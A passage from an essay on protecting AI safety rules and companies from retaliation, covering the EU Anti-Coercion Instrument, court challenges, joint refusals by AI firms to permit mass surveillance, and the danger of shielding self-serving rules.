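Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council strike provisional agreement on anti-coercion instrument* reports that the negotiators who agreed on the law expected the whole process to take at most a year. Sidley points out that the second step has no strict deadline.

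The EU does not appear to have used the instrument over its digital rules, although it has had opportunities. In July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a tariff after the fine on Google (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). If he wanted the fine reversed, the threat fits the idea of coercion well. The American government would answer that it was defending its companies against discrimination, and the EU has to consider whether a foreign government has a legitimate concern.

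*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, from the think tank GTPO, offers an explanation for the delay. It counts 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. Even the broadest directly affected only seven countries, so at least eight others would have had to support a finding of coercion and risk becoming targets themselves. A tariff on French wine hurts France far more than Finland, so Finland has a reason to leave the confrontation to others, which is another example of the second-order free-rider problem.

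The instrument is meant to raise K, but its effect depends on how likely the other side thinks countermeasures are. If countermeasures would cost the United States $10 billion and American officials see a 5% chance that the EU will impose them, the threat adds only $500 million to the expected cost. GTPO wants the Commission to decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over the countermeasures. The Commission is also preparing a fund or similar scheme to support countries that suffer retaliation. Spreading the loss would reduce P for each target and make the target less likely to give way.

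### Courts and joint commitments

Courts mainly reduce P, by suspending a penalty before it has done its full damage. They can also raise K by making officials reveal their reasons. A company that expects to win in court also has less reason to give in. The two rulings on Anthropic show that the outcome depends heavily on which law a government uses and how far judges defer to it on security. Courts offer less help against attack ads, which the American constitution protects, or against a foreign tariff. The 16-city study found less antisocial punishment where the rule of law was stronger, which is encouraging but only a correlation.

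Companies can also protect one another by adopting the same limit. Suppose a government buys AI from five companies and only one refuses to allow mass surveillance. The government can punish that company and buy from the other four, at the cost of switching supplier. If all five refuse, it must either accept the limit or do without their models. The government therefore loses more by retaliating when companies commit jointly, which makes any one of them less likely to give way.

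A joint refusal is fragile because each company can gain by abandoning it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how quickly a punisher may find another supplier. If five companies each had a 90% chance of holding out, and decided independently, the chance that all five would hold out would be only 59% (0.9⁵). In practice, the first departure would probably encourage others.

Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but these didn't bind them to common limits on military use or require them to support a signatory that faced retaliation. A stronger agreement could make a company pay a penalty for leaving, or commit every signatory to refuse work that another lost for keeping to the agreed limits. Such an agreement might conflict with competition law, because companies that agree not to sell something can also use the agreement to keep prices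 high or keep newcomers out.

### The risk of protecting bad rules

Critics can fairly object that these measures might protect harmful rules and self-serving companies. In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, for example, contributions made the group poorer. If its players had adopted the rule that Ertan and colleagues' groups chose, which allowed fines only for low contributors, the high contributors would have been safe from fines even though they did the most harm.

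The Anti-Coercion Instrument has the same problem, because it could help a protectionist digital rule as much as a good safety rule. The EU also decides for itself whether it is a victim, much as the United States does under Section 301. GTPO's proposal would make this worse in one respect, because the Commission would judge whether a foreign government was coercing it over one of the Commission's own fines.

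The best protection is to restrict penalties on the target of retaliation while leaving the safety rule open to challenge. A company that thinks a safety law is useless should be able to criticise it, lobby for its repeal and ask a court to strike it down. A government that thinks a foreign AI law discriminates against its companies can take the case to an outside tribunal, though the World Trade Organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. These routes make the challenger argue about the rule itself, whereas a tariff on wine or a ban on unrelated contracts can succeed even if the rule is good.

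Protection should also apply to particular conduct, not to everything a company does. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance can deserve protection even if a licensing law it supports would handicap smaller rivals. Whistleblower laws already work roughly this way. They protect an employee from retaliation for reporting a danger, but she can still lose her job for something else. Cases are harder when the limit itself is self-serving, such as an agreement among large developers not to release open-weight models. Someone independent would have to judge whether that agreement reduced a real danger or only removed competition, but the companies that signed it would have most of the technical evidence.
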